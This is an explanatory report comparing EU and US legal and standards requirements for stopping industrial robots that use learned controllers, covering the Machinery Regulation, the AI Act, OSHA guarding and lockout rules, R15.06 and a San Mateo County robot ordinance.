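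A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* entered the work programme in May 2024. The German standards body DIN's entry for the same part, *Artificial intelligence*, describes requirements for AI inside safety functions, AI used to develop safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI. The parcel cell's light curtain is in the last group. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 2 is to provide guidance and Part 3 examples.

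Work on the specification has been slow. Voting and comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A committee draft can still change considerably before publication, so manufacturers cannot rely on it as the basis for a certificate.

### What a certificate for AI-based person detection would have to cover

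Suppliers are nevertheless bringing AI into safety products. *Autonomy Demands Safety* (Stackpole, September 2026) describes AI as a driving force behind safety systems that let people and machines work together more closely and in more changeable ways. This trend does not show that a learned detector has been certified. A camera system may have a certificate for its distance measurement, its computer or its network connection, while the neural network that labels people is not part of the safety function. A certificate supports a learned protective stop only if it names person detection as the safety function and gives its PL or SIL.

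It would also have to cover the network's mistakes, because the rate of random hardware failures doesn't include people the network fails to detect. Suppose a detector recognizes 99.99% of the technician's reaches into the parcel cell. At 1.25 reaches per hour, it misses one about every 8,000 hours. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is too high even for PL a, the lowest grade. PL d would require fewer than one miss in 1.25 million reaches.

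TR 5469 recommends testing human detection on a database large enough to demonstrate the target failure rate with the desired confidence. For PL d in the parcel cell, the detector would have to detect 3.75 million reaches without a miss, the same number as on the test rig. A hundred consecutive video frames of one reach would not count as a hundred tests, because they show the same arm in the same light. The database would also need correct labels and enough variety in clothing, posture and lighting to represent the cells where customers will install the detector. The EU also requires an outside body to assess certain learned safety components.

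## What does EU law require?

EU law requires that a robot can stop safely whatever its control software does, but it does not prescribe a hardware switch. The main law is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Some law firms' web pages still give 14 January, the date in the regulation as first published, which the EU corrected in July 2023.

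A robot that a manufacturer first supplies in the EU before 20 January has to meet the Directive, and dealers can keep selling it after that date. Robots first supplied from that date on have to meet the Regulation. The Regulation does not cover robots for military or police purposes, or those built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's laws on electrical and radio equipment, so it is less clear whether it would cover a future home robot than a factory arm.

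The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, a term that includes a company building a parcel cell for its own use. A business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the same duties. For example, the owner of the parcel cell might install a learned controller that the original manufacturer had not planned for. If the controller only changes the order in which parcels are sorted, the owner has no new duties. But if it makes the arm reach into a new area, so that the cell needs a second light curtain and changes to the safety controller, the owner must reassess the cell's conformity.

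### What Annex III requires of a stop

Annex III of the regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. They are mandatory, but each applies only if the machine presents the corresponding hazard. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

Section 1.2.1 covers control systems in general, so it applies to a learned controller as well as to the safety controller. It requires that neither a fault in the control system nor an error in its logic lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer can't guarantee that a learned controller will never make an error, but it can make sure that errors don't endanger anyone, for example with a separate protective stop or an arm too weak to cause injury.

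Once a machine has received a stop command, nothing may prevent it from stopping. A learned controller must therefore not be able to cancel or delay the command, for example to finish placing a parcel. The rule does not cover a failure to give the command, such as when a network meant to detect hands misses one. The manufacturer has to deal with that failure under other requirements.

The same section restricts what a machine may learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The parcel robot may learn a better grip from experience, but a year without an accident does not allow it to raise its own speed limit from 250 to 400 mm per second.

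Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also stay within a defined task and movement space. A safety controller can enforce the movement space with the position limits that industrial robots already have. The task is harder to enforce. If the arm picks up a hammer that someone left on the conveyor, it is still inside its movement space but may have gone beyond its task, and no light curtain or position monitor would detect that.

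Manufacturers of these machines must enable recording of data on how software-based safety systems make their decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years. Authorities can request both to check conformity, which could help them find out why a learned safety system failed to stop an arm.

Section 1.2.4 covers the stops that people operate:

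- **Normal stop.** The machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and each workstation needs one that makes the machine safe there. Stop controls take priority over start controls. Once the movement has ended, the energy supply to the actuators, such as the motors, has to be cut off.
- **Operational stop.** If the work requires the actuators to stay powered, the control system has to monitor the standstill and maintain it.
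- **Emergency stop.** The device has to be easy to see and reach, and it must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. It has to work in every operating mode, so a manufacturer cannot disable it while a robot is learning or undergoing maintenance.

The law, like the standards, treats the emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards. Portable hand-held or hand-guided machines do not need one. Other machines are exempt if an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. A small robot arm whose normal stop is as fast as any emergency stop might in principle qualify for this exemption.

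Section 1.4 sets out the requirements for automatic safeguards. An interlocked gate must trigger a stop whenever it is open, and it also needs a lock if someone could reach the danger before the movement ends. A light curtain must keep people from reaching machine parts while those parts are moving. If a component of the light curtain fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.

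Section 1.2.6 covers failures of the power supply or the network connection. Neither losing power nor regaining it may create a hazard, so the arm must not drop a parcel on the technician when the power fails or start unexpectedly when it returns. The same applies to the network connection, so if the learned controller runs on a remote server, the arm must remain safe when the connection fails mid-movement.

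### Robots that move around

Chapter 3 of Annex III adds requirements for mobile machines, including autonomous ones. A wheeled robot that carries parcels between cells would count as autonomous if it can carry out its safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. It must then work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it.

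Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function, which lets a person check on it remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, but the machine must be unable to operate while the function is inactive. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and warn of dangerous situations. The only actions it may let the supervisor take are stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and state.

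One sentence in these rules permits the supervisor to act only while the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, it would forbid a remote stop after a camera failure, when the supervisor might most need one. That would conflict with section 1.2.1, which requires stopping to be unimpeded. A designer can avoid the problem by making the robot stop by itself when the camera or a protective device fails. This also fits another rule in chapter 3, which requires the control system to perform the safety functions itself even when a supervisor gives orders.

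Section 1.2.4, which covers normal, operational and emergency stops, does not apply to travelling. If a wheeled robot has an arm, the arm falls under that section and the wheels under section 3.3.3. The robot must be able to brake and stop safely at every load, speed and gradient the manufacturer allows. Where safety requires it, a driver must also have an emergency device with a "fully independent" control, in case the main device fails.

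Remote-controlled machines have to stop automatically when the driver loses control, when a stop signal arrives, or when the system detects a fault in a safety-related part. They also have to stop if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

### Do these rules require deterministic hardware?

None of these provisions requires a Performance Level (PL), a second channel or a stopping time in milliseconds, and none uses the word "deterministic". Section 1.2.1 mentions hardware only to require that its faults not create a hazard.

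The regulation also allows software to perform safety functions. Its list of safety components includes emergency stop devices, "software ensuring safety functions" and components that use machine learning. The EU created an assessment procedure for safety components that use machine learning, which implies that it did not mean to ban them.

The belief that the law requires a hardware switch still has some basis. A normal stop has to end with the energy supply cut off, so software that only commands a speed of zero is not enough. The time limit for validation signals amounts to a watchdog timer. The "fully independent" control resembles the separation from AI that engineers want, but "independent" here means independent of the main braking device, and the rule assumes a driver can operate the control.

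The regulation indirectly requires a deterministic response, meaning a stop with a known maximum time, when a manufacturer relies on a light curtain. Protective devices must be at an adequate distance from the danger, and for a light curtain that distance depends on the arm's longest stopping time. A fixed fence does not require a known stopping time for this purpose, because it keeps people out however long the arm moves.

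The stop's independence from the learned controller follows in a similar way. In principle, a manufacturer could run both on the same computer and prove that the learned controller can never interfere with the stop. But the proof would have to cover everything they share, including the memory, operating system and power supply. With a separate safety controller, the proof is much shorter.

### How harmonised standards supply the architecture

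According to the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give its reasons, following harmonised standards is voluntary. A manufacturer may choose another technical solution and show in the technical file that it meets the requirements. Most of the architecture that people think the law requires comes from these standards.

| Section of Annex III | Result the law requires | What technical standards add |
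|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 Control systems | Faults and errors do not create hazards | Performance Levels, circuit categories and fault detection |
| 1.2.4.1 Normal stop | The machine stops safely, then the power goes | Stop categories 0 and 1 |
| 1.2.4.2 Operational stop | The machine stays still under power | Stop category 2 and monitoring of the standstill |
| 1.2.4.3 Emergency stop | A person can avert danger in any mode | Contacts with direct opening action, and rules on stop categories |
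| 1.4.3 Protective devices | People cannot reach moving parts in motion | Formulas for the safety distance |

The robot standard currently gives a presumption of conformity, but only under the outgoing Directive. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cited both parts of EN ISO 10218:2025, the European edition, in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026. It also cited the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards. The same decision repeals the Directive's entire list of standards on 20 January 2027, so these citations last only about four and a half months.

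The standards then need a new citation under the regulation. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the Commission's expert group on machinery, shows that the first list of cited standards was still unpublished in April 2026 and that the Commission considered it a priority. A manufacturer launching a robot in late January has to check whether the list is out and includes the robot standard. If not, the manufacturer can still build the same stop to the same standard, but has to show how it meets each legal requirement without a presumption of conformity.

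Even if the standard were cited, the presumption of conformity would cover only the requirements it addresses. The robot standard's European edition matches its clauses to the old Directive, which left gaps in dealing with AI and other new technologies, according to the regulation's recitals. A robot could therefore fully comply with the standard and still need separate evidence that, for example, it correctly records a learned safety system's decisions.

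The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for the European standards bodies to deliver new standards, including for autonomous mobile machinery. The Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity, but only if suitable standards do not arrive and it does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

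### When an outside body has to assess the stop

Most robot manufacturers can assess conformity themselves, because industrial robots as such are not on the list in Annex I of the regulation, which covers products that need a stricter procedure. The list does include some of the components that stop robots. For these, the manufacturer may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments.

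| Product | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| Robot with no self-evolving machine learning in its safety functions | The manufacturer |
| Light curtain or safety controller, built to harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements | The manufacturer, or a notified body if the manufacturer prefers |
| Light curtain or safety controller, not built fully to such standards | A notified body |
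| Safety component with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning | A notified body |
| Robot with a built-in self-evolving system that performs safety functions | A notified body, for that system only |

Standards are therefore less voluntary than they seem for makers of light curtains and safety controllers, who have to pay for an outside assessment if they don't follow them. A robot manufacturer can depart from the robot standard without triggering such an assessment.

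Self-evolving safety components are in Part A of Annex I, so a notified body must assess them whichever standards the manufacturer follows. It can examine a sample of the product, the manufacturer's whole quality system, or each unit. The EU says it is this strict because such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and are connected to other systems. Once a notified body has assessed a component, a robot manufacturer does not need a second assessment just to install it.

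The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it goes on sale. A recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A network with fixed parameters can no longer learn, which favours an exemption. But its behaviour comes from training rather than a programmer's rules, and it raises the same concerns about data and opacity.

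How the definition is read may make little difference for a hand detector that a supplier sells separately. Devices that detect people are in Part B of Annex I, so the supplier needs a notified body unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. Standards don't yet do this for learned detectors, since the international specification for AI in safety functions is still a draft. The definition matters more if a robot manufacturer builds a fixed network into the robot, because under the narrow reading the manufacturer could assess it without a notified body.

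The regulation allows self-evolving safety components but forbids machines to change their own rules in hazardous ways. These provisions are compatible if the component learns only within limits that the manufacturer has fixed. For instance, a hand detector could keep learning in use to reduce false alarms from brown cardboard. The manufacturer would have to show that this learning could not make the detector miss more hands, which would be difficult.

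In the parcel cell, the learned controller selects the movements, but the light curtain triggers the stop. The cell therefore doesn't need a notified body to assess it under the rules for self-evolving safety systems, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep machine learning out of the stop.

A learned system that only requests extra stops is a less certain case. If the risk assessment relies on those stops to protect the technician, the system performs a safety function. If the cell is safe enough without them, the manufacturer can argue that the system performs no safety function, because its failure would not increase the risk beyond the level already accepted.

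### The AI Act's stop button

The EU's AI Act also has a stop requirement. Under Article 14, as adopted in 2024, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A software stop could count as a "similar procedure". Like an emergency stop, such a button could not replace a protective stop.

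The 2024 text classified AI in machinery as high-risk if two conditions were met: the AI was a safety component or itself a product under the machinery law, and the product needed a third-party conformity assessment. A learned hand detector that falls under Part A would meet both. The parcel robot's learned controller would normally fail the second, because it performs no safety function.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Manufacturers of Section A products must meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as well as the product law. For Section B products, only the classification rule and a few other provisions of the AI Act apply. Article 14 is not one of them, so it will not bind robot manufacturers directly. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French workplace-risk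 organisation EUROGIP, describes the practical effect as excluding the AI Act's technical obligations.

The substance of Article 14 is meant to return through the machinery law. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that law's Annex III through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by a law. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

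The change removes no stop requirement that was already in force for robots. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations for AI in products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, the new machinery requirements will apply by that date, when Article 14 would otherwise have started to apply. The emergency stop and the other requirements of Annex III will already apply from January 2027.

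The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two, so the Commission would have to adopt the acts by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If it is late, Article 14 will not apply in the meantime, because Section B excludes it.

The wording of the new requirements will also matter, because the Commission must "reflect" Article 14 but does not have to copy it. A close copy might add little to the rules on stopping, since Annex III already requires an emergency stop on most machines. Other parts of Article 14 could add more, such as the requirement that the people in charge be able to understand the AI's limitations and disregard its output.

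Until standards for high-risk AI exist under the machinery law, manufacturers can follow those cited under the AI Act and be presumed to conform with the corresponding parts of the machinery law's Annex III.

### The dispute over the change

The machinery industry wanted a single set of rules. In plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, says that the AI Act causes uncertainty and delays the use of AI in industry, and warns of "burdensome double regulation". For example, a company selling a learned hand detector would have had to assess its risks and keep records under both laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) likewise describes the change as replacing a dual framework with mainly sector-specific rules.

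The amending regulation itself contains an argument against this view. One recital says the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency. It also says manufacturers can build the AI assessment into their existing risk and quality management. Another recital acknowledges that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps". The two recitals are compatible, because the AI Act covers hazards that older machinery rules largely overlooked, but a manufacturer could still have had to document the same detector twice.

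During the negotiations, VDMA also complained that lawmakers had burdened the move to Section B with complicated new provisions. It recommended keeping the original rules if lawmakers could not agree on a real simplification, because a halfway solution might create more confusion. The final law only partly resolves this concern. Manufacturers will have one main law to follow, but they do not yet know what the delegated acts will require. If the Commission transfers the AI Act's requirements almost unchanged, manufacturers will save more on procedure than on engineering. If it weakens them, learned safety components in machines could face milder rules than comparable AI in other products, contrary to the law's stated aim of consistent protection.

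Industry groups had also asked for more time to prepare for the Machinery Regulation's own AI rules. Their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) warned that companies and authorities might interpret some requirements differently. According to IBF Solutions, the groups wanted the AI provisions delayed by at least 24 months. The 2026 amendment did not grant a delay, and the Commission's September decision still gives 20 January 2027 as the date the Directive ends. Manufacturers will therefore have to decide whether a trained network with fixed parameters is "self-evolving" before the law defines the term.

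## What do US rules require, and how do they differ from Europe's?

The United States has no federal workplace safety standard specifically for robots, and an industrial robot does not need general government approval before sale. The binding rules are mainly workplace rules for employers, who must guard machines and keep them from starting during repairs. A voluntary standard covers the detailed design of the stop, and it closely follows the international standard that European manufacturers use.

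### The general rules that cover robots

OSHA says on its robotics page that "there are currently no specific OSHA standards for the robotics industry." The page lists general rules, such as those on machine guarding, electrical equipment and noise. It also lists industry standards, with a note that these are not OSHA regulations. Some websites describe OSHA guidance on humanoids and a planned rule. The page lists neither, but OSHA may still be planning a rule, because plans for new rules appear in a separate federal regulatory agenda.

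The general rule on machine guarding, 29 CFR 1910.212, comes closest to requiring a protective stop. Employers must protect the operator and anyone else in the machine area from hazards such as rotating parts and rollers that could draw in a hand. Its examples of suitable methods are barriers, two-hand controls and electronic safety devices, so the owner of the parcel cell could choose a fence or a light curtain. The rule does not specify a safety distance, a Performance Level (PL) or a stopping time for either.

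The rule dates from the early 1970s, and its list of hazards fits some robot accidents better than others. In *Perez v. Loren Cook Company* (2015), a lathe had thrown a 12-pound workpiece at a worker and killed him. A federal appeals court decided that the rule covers the routine by-products of a machine's work, such as flying chips, but not the catastrophic ejection of a large object. An employer whose robot arm made a wild movement after a fault might try a similar argument. That argument would be weaker if the robot had a learned controller, because movements that nobody planned in detail are part of its normal operation.

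Where no specific rule covers a hazard, OSHA can use the General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or substantially reduced it.

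How OSHA defines the hazard could decide a case about a learned controller. Suppose the parcel robot's network misclassifies a brown sleeve as cardboard and the arm crushes the technician's hand. If OSHA defines the hazard as this particular error, the employer can argue that nobody in the industry knew about it. A more natural definition is a powerful arm moving within reach of a person, since the injury is the same whatever made the arm move. The industry has recognized that hazard for decades, and a light curtain is a feasible remedy.

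States can run their own OSHA-approved programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal one and may be stricter. California runs its own, so the requirements for a parcel cell there can differ from those in Ohio, where federal OSHA inspects private workplaces.

OSHA's technical manual covers robots in more detail, but it is a guide for inspectors and creates no duties for employers. Its checklist includes whether anyone has disabled the safeguards and whether the software follows the ISO standard for validating safety controls. The manual also recommends a separate risk assessment for each installation, even for identical equipment, because one robot may be next to a wall and another next to a walkway. To follow this advice, a company with the same learned controller in 20 parcel cells would need 20 assessments. OSHA recommends reviewing an assessment whenever the application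 changes, which would include installing a retrained network that altered how the arm moves.

### Why a stop button does not count as lockout

OSHA's lockout/tagout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, applies when someone services or maintains a machine that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. To replace a motor in the parcel robot's gripper, for example, the technician first shuts the robot down, then opens a disconnect switch that physically cuts off the power and locks the switch in the off position with a personal padlock. The technician then releases or restrains any stored energy, for instance by supporting a raised arm, and checks that the robot cannot start. Normally, only the person who attached the padlock may remove it. Tagout uses a warning tag instead of a lock and is mainly for switches that cannot be locked.

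The rule expressly excludes push buttons and other control-circuit devices from its definition of energy-isolating devices. This excludes emergency stop buttons, however reliable their circuits are. A colleague who does not know the technician is inside the cell can release the button and restart the robot. Safe Torque Off (STO) also leaves dangerous voltages on the motor terminals, and the gripper may still contain compressed air.

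Two accidents described in OSHA's manual show how a stationary robot can be dangerous. In one, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. In the other, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then sent a signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and hit the worker with its arm. If a robot had a learned controller, a technician would find it even harder to predict which changes in the surroundings might make it move.

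OSHA's manual describes a monitored stop after which the robot may resume automatically once the sensors detect nobody in the safeguarded space. Automatic restart suits a cell where people often step in and out, but it could kill a technician making repairs where the sensors cannot see.

The rule doesn't require a padlock for minor servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Clearing a parcel jam ten times a shift could qualify, but replacing the gripper motor would not. For the jam, the light curtain and its protective stop would be the alternative protection, so an inspector would have reason to ask how reliable they are. If the arm runs from an ordinary wall socket, the technician can unplug it instead of using a padlock, if this removes all the hazardous energy and the technician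 keeps the plug under personal control.

When a technician can find a fault only while the power is on, OSHA's manual calls for manual mode, with reduced speed and the enabling switch.

The word "unexpectedly" has also limited the rule. In a 1996 case about machines at a General Motors plant, a federal appeals court held that the rule did not apply because the machines gave workers ample warning before starting. OSHA later proposed deleting the word "unexpected" from the rule but dropped the idea in 2019. The court's ruling might exempt a robot that sounds an alarm and waits before every restart, but it would not exempt one that can resume as soon as its learned controller detects a parcel.

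Also in 2019, OSHA asked the public whether to modernize the lockout rule, focusing on control-circuit devices and robots. Supporters of a change can point out that a PL e circuit fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours on average, while people forget padlocks much more often. But that figure counts only faults in the circuit, not cases where a colleague resets it. With a padlock, the person who would be hurt controls the restart. A safety-rated switch that each worker could lock individually would also give them that control, but it would leave the motor terminals live.

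### A fatal accident and its penalties

OSHA can punish employers for dangerous robot installations even without a rule about robots, as a case in Alabama shows. In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Cusseta. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, entered a robot station with colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her, and she died of her injuries.

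That December, OSHA cited Ajin and two staffing agencies for 23 violations and proposed penalties of about $2.57 million. The main citations concerned lockout, because workers had entered the station without shutting off and securing the machine's energy. OSHA also found inadequate guarding. The maximum penalty for one willful violation was then $124,709, but the total was much higher because OSHA cited some failures separately for each instance, which it does only in especially serious cases.

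In 2020, Ajin also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge of willfully violating the lockout rule and causing a worker's death. The court fined the company $500,000, the legal maximum, ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate, and put it on probation for three years.

The robot did not have a learned controller, but the employer's duty would have been the same if it had. The citations depended on whether people were inside while the robot could still restart, not on why it restarted.

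Most penalties are far smaller. In January 2025, OSHA set maximum penalties of $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one. An employer with a single unguarded robot and no earlier violations might therefore be fined less than a good safety system costs. The risk of a lawsuit, higher insurance costs or a halt in production can be a stronger incentive.

### The American robot standard

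The main US robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is a voluntary consensus standard written by industry and other experts. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group, published it on October 29, 2025, to replace the 2012 edition. Parts 1 and 2, which cover the robot and the complete installation, are the American version of the two parts of ISO 10218:2025. A manufacturer can therefore design one stop for both the US and Europe, with the same default reliability levels, but it still has to check for national differences.

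Part 3 covers the companies that use robots, including their risk assessments and safe operation. This suits American law, which places the main duties on these companies. Part 3 is only about 29 pages long, based on page counts from ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, which lists 374 pages for the first two parts and 403 for all three.

OSHA's robotics pages still cite the 2012 edition of the robot safety standard. OSHA's manual recommends using the latest edition of each standard, but an inspector who relied on the manual's detailed references would miss the newer material. The 2025 edition spells out many requirements for safety functions that the 2012 edition only implied. It also requires companies to consider cyberattacks, which matters if an intruder could change a robot's speed limit or replace its learned controller.

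A new edition of the standard does not automatically make existing robots illegal. OSHA describes the 2012 edition as forward-looking, meaning it mainly concerned new installations, and lists a separate technical report on applying it to older ones. If the parcel cell dates from 2018 and meets the 2012 edition, the owner does not have to replace its safety controller merely because A3 has published a new edition. But if the owner adds a learned controller that moves the arm in new ways, a new risk assessment may show that the old stop is inadequate.

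### How a voluntary standard gains force

OSHA cannot cite an employer for violating R15.06, but it can use the standard as evidence in a case under the General Duty Clause. The standard's published warnings help show that the industry recognizes a hazard, and its published safeguards help show that a remedy is feasible. ANSI, which sells the standard, says that regulators and auditors use it as a reference point. That is consistent with OSHA's manual, which refers inspectors to R15.06 throughout.

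Employers can enforce the standard more directly through contracts. OSHA's manual describes how an employer can write the standard into the integrator's statement of work and check compliance when the integrator hands over the installation. If the parcel cell's light curtain were too close to the arm, the employer could refuse to accept the cell until the integrator moved the curtain. The contract can also require a stop that is independent of the learned controller, which no federal rule explicitly requires.

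An insurer can also make coverage or a lower premium conditional on compliance. A small company without a safety engineer may find this more persuasive than a remote chance of an OSHA inspection. But insurers set their own conditions, so the requirements are not uniform.

Product liability puts pressure on the manufacturer. State workers' compensation laws generally prevent injured workers from suing their own employer, but they can sue the companies that made or integrated the robot. If R15.06 calls for a protective stop and the robot had none, the worker's lawyer can cite the missing stop as evidence that the design was defective. In most states, a manufacturer can cite its compliance with the standard in its defence, but compliance does not guarantee that it will win. In 2023, however, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a decision to keep evidence of compliance with industry standards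 from the jury in a strict-liability case about a scaffold.

These pressures are weakest for a new hazard. Lawyers, insurers and buyers can check a light curtain against a detailed published rule, but no standard is yet as detailed for a hand detector that uses machine learning.

### Electrical rules and product listing

NFPA 79, the US electrical standard for industrial machines, is also voluntary unless a contract or local code adopts it. It covers details that OSHA's general rules omit, such as which stop categories an emergency stop may use. A buyer who specifies both R15.06 and NFPA 79 will get a stop much like the one ISO and IEC standards describe.

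The United States is stricter than Europe about who checks electrical equipment. OSHA requires employers to use approved electrical equipment. This normally means equipment with the mark of a nationally recognized testing laboratory, a private organization that OSHA has accepted to certify products, if any such laboratory certifies or lists that type of product. Europe's CE marking is not a substitute, because manufacturers can often affix it without an outside test.

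OSHA's robotics page includes UL 1740, a standard for robots and robotic equipment. A laboratory can test an arm against the standard and then list the product. For custom-built equipment, the rules allow the employer to rely on the manufacturer's test data, and local inspectors often accept a laboratory's on-site evaluation.

A listing mark, like any certificate, covers only the standard named on it. A laboratory may have tested the arm for electric shock and fire without seeing the parcel cell. The distance to the light curtain depends on how the integrator arranged the equipment in that cell, so those tests would not cover it.

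### Robots in homes

OSHA's rules protect employees, so they do not protect a family from its own household robot. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees most products used at home, has no mandatory standard specific to household robots. However, a company must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. The commission usually acts after a product is on sale. OSHA notes that the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, excludes service robots and consumer products.

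It is harder to tell which rules cover hired robots. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a San Francisco company, Tau Robotics, whose humanoids clean homes for $30 an hour, supervised by remote operators. The resident is not the company's employee, and a robot the company still owns may not clearly be a consumer product. If the robot injured the resident, a lawsuit might be the most direct remedy.

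### San Mateo County's kill-switch proposal

In August 2026, Ray Mueller, a supervisor in San Mateo County, California, sought to regulate humanoid robots before they become common by proposing that businesses such as restaurants and shops need permits for them. Cartwright (2026), in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*, reported that applicants would have to show that their robots had emergency kill switches and no active recalls or pattern of catastrophic failure. A trained person on site would also have to supervise the robots at all times, so remote supervision like Tau's would not be enough.

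San Mateo County's Board of Supervisors unanimously passed a resolution on August 11. As KQED explains, the resolution only directed county staff to draft an ordinance, so it did not oblige any business to install a kill switch. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) nevertheless described kill switches and permits as "new requirements".

On September 15, the supervisors voted 4–0 to advance the ordinance, which applies only in unincorporated areas (those outside any city), according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). Three days later, TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) reported that the ordinance was still awaiting final adoption and would take effect 30 days after that. A business planning to use a robot in those areas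 now needs to check whether the supervisors have held the final vote.

The ordinance differs from the August proposal. TechSpot's account mentions safety and manufacturer information, an economic impact assessment and a plan for displaced workers, but no kill switch. The ordinance also extends beyond humanoids. It covers robots that run on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, use cameras or sensors, and operate with some autonomy in places open to workers or the public. A wheeled delivery robot could need a permit, but the parcel arm would not if it ran on mains power.

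The battery criterion reflects one of Mueller's main concerns, fire. Permit fees could pay for the special equipment firefighters need for burning lithium-ion batteries. Mueller told KQED that the permits would give the county data on safety problems and lost jobs. Mueller also said the legislation was not meant to put guardrails on the technology, but a mandatory kill switch would go further than collecting data.

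If the county requires a stop switch, it will have to specify whether the switch may end the robot's program or must cut the power. Cutting the power could make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed the switch. Holly Elmore of the advocacy group Pause AI told ABC7 San Francisco that it is hard to anticipate everything that could go wrong. This is a good reason to want a stop that works whatever the cause of the problem.

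### One robot arm in two legal systems

Suppose an integrator builds two identical parcel cells in early 2027, one for a warehouse in France and one for a warehouse in Ohio. In each cell, a learned controller selects the robot arm's movements, and a separate light curtain and safety controller stop the arm.

In France, the integrator is legally the manufacturer of the cell. Before handing it over, the integrator has to assess the risks, show in a technical file how the cell meets the Machinery Regulation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. Because machine learning plays no part in the safety functions, the integrator can assess conformity itself, without a notified body. The warehouse, as the employer, is covered by a 2009 EU directive on work equipment, which requires it to provide suitable machines and, where appropriate for the hazards and the normal stopping time,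 an emergency stop.

In Ohio, the integrator does not have to send a safety file to any federal authority or sign a declaration like the European one. The warehouse will probably require compliance with R15.06 in the contract and look for a testing laboratory's mark on the electrical equipment. Once employees work near the arm, the warehouse has to guard it and have a lockout procedure for repairs. OSHA may never visit, but the warehouse has to notify it within eight hours if the arm kills someone, and within 24 hours if an employee loses a finger or is admitted to hospital.

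| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty? | The manufacturer, which can be the integrator or a company building for its own use | The employer whose workers are in danger |
| When does it begin? | Before the cell goes on sale or into use | When employees are exposed to the hazard |
| What does binding law say about stopping? | It lists results, such as an emergency stop that works in every operating mode | It requires guarding and, during servicing, isolation from energy |
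| What shows compliance? | Technical file, declaration of conformity and CE marking | No single document; safeguards, lockout procedures, listing marks and records all count |
| Who enforces the rules? | National market surveillance authorities and labour inspectors | OSHA or a state programme |
| What can they impose? | Sales bans, recalls and penalties set by each country | Orders to correct the hazard and penalties for each violation |

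Suppose the integrator replaces the light curtain with a learned hand detector. For now, a supplier that sells the detector separately in the EU must have a notified body assess it, whether or not the network keeps learning. American federal law has no equivalent procedure for learned safety components. R15.06 would still call for a suitable reliability level, and the customer could demand an independent certificate, but OSHA would not have to approve the detector before the warehouse used it.

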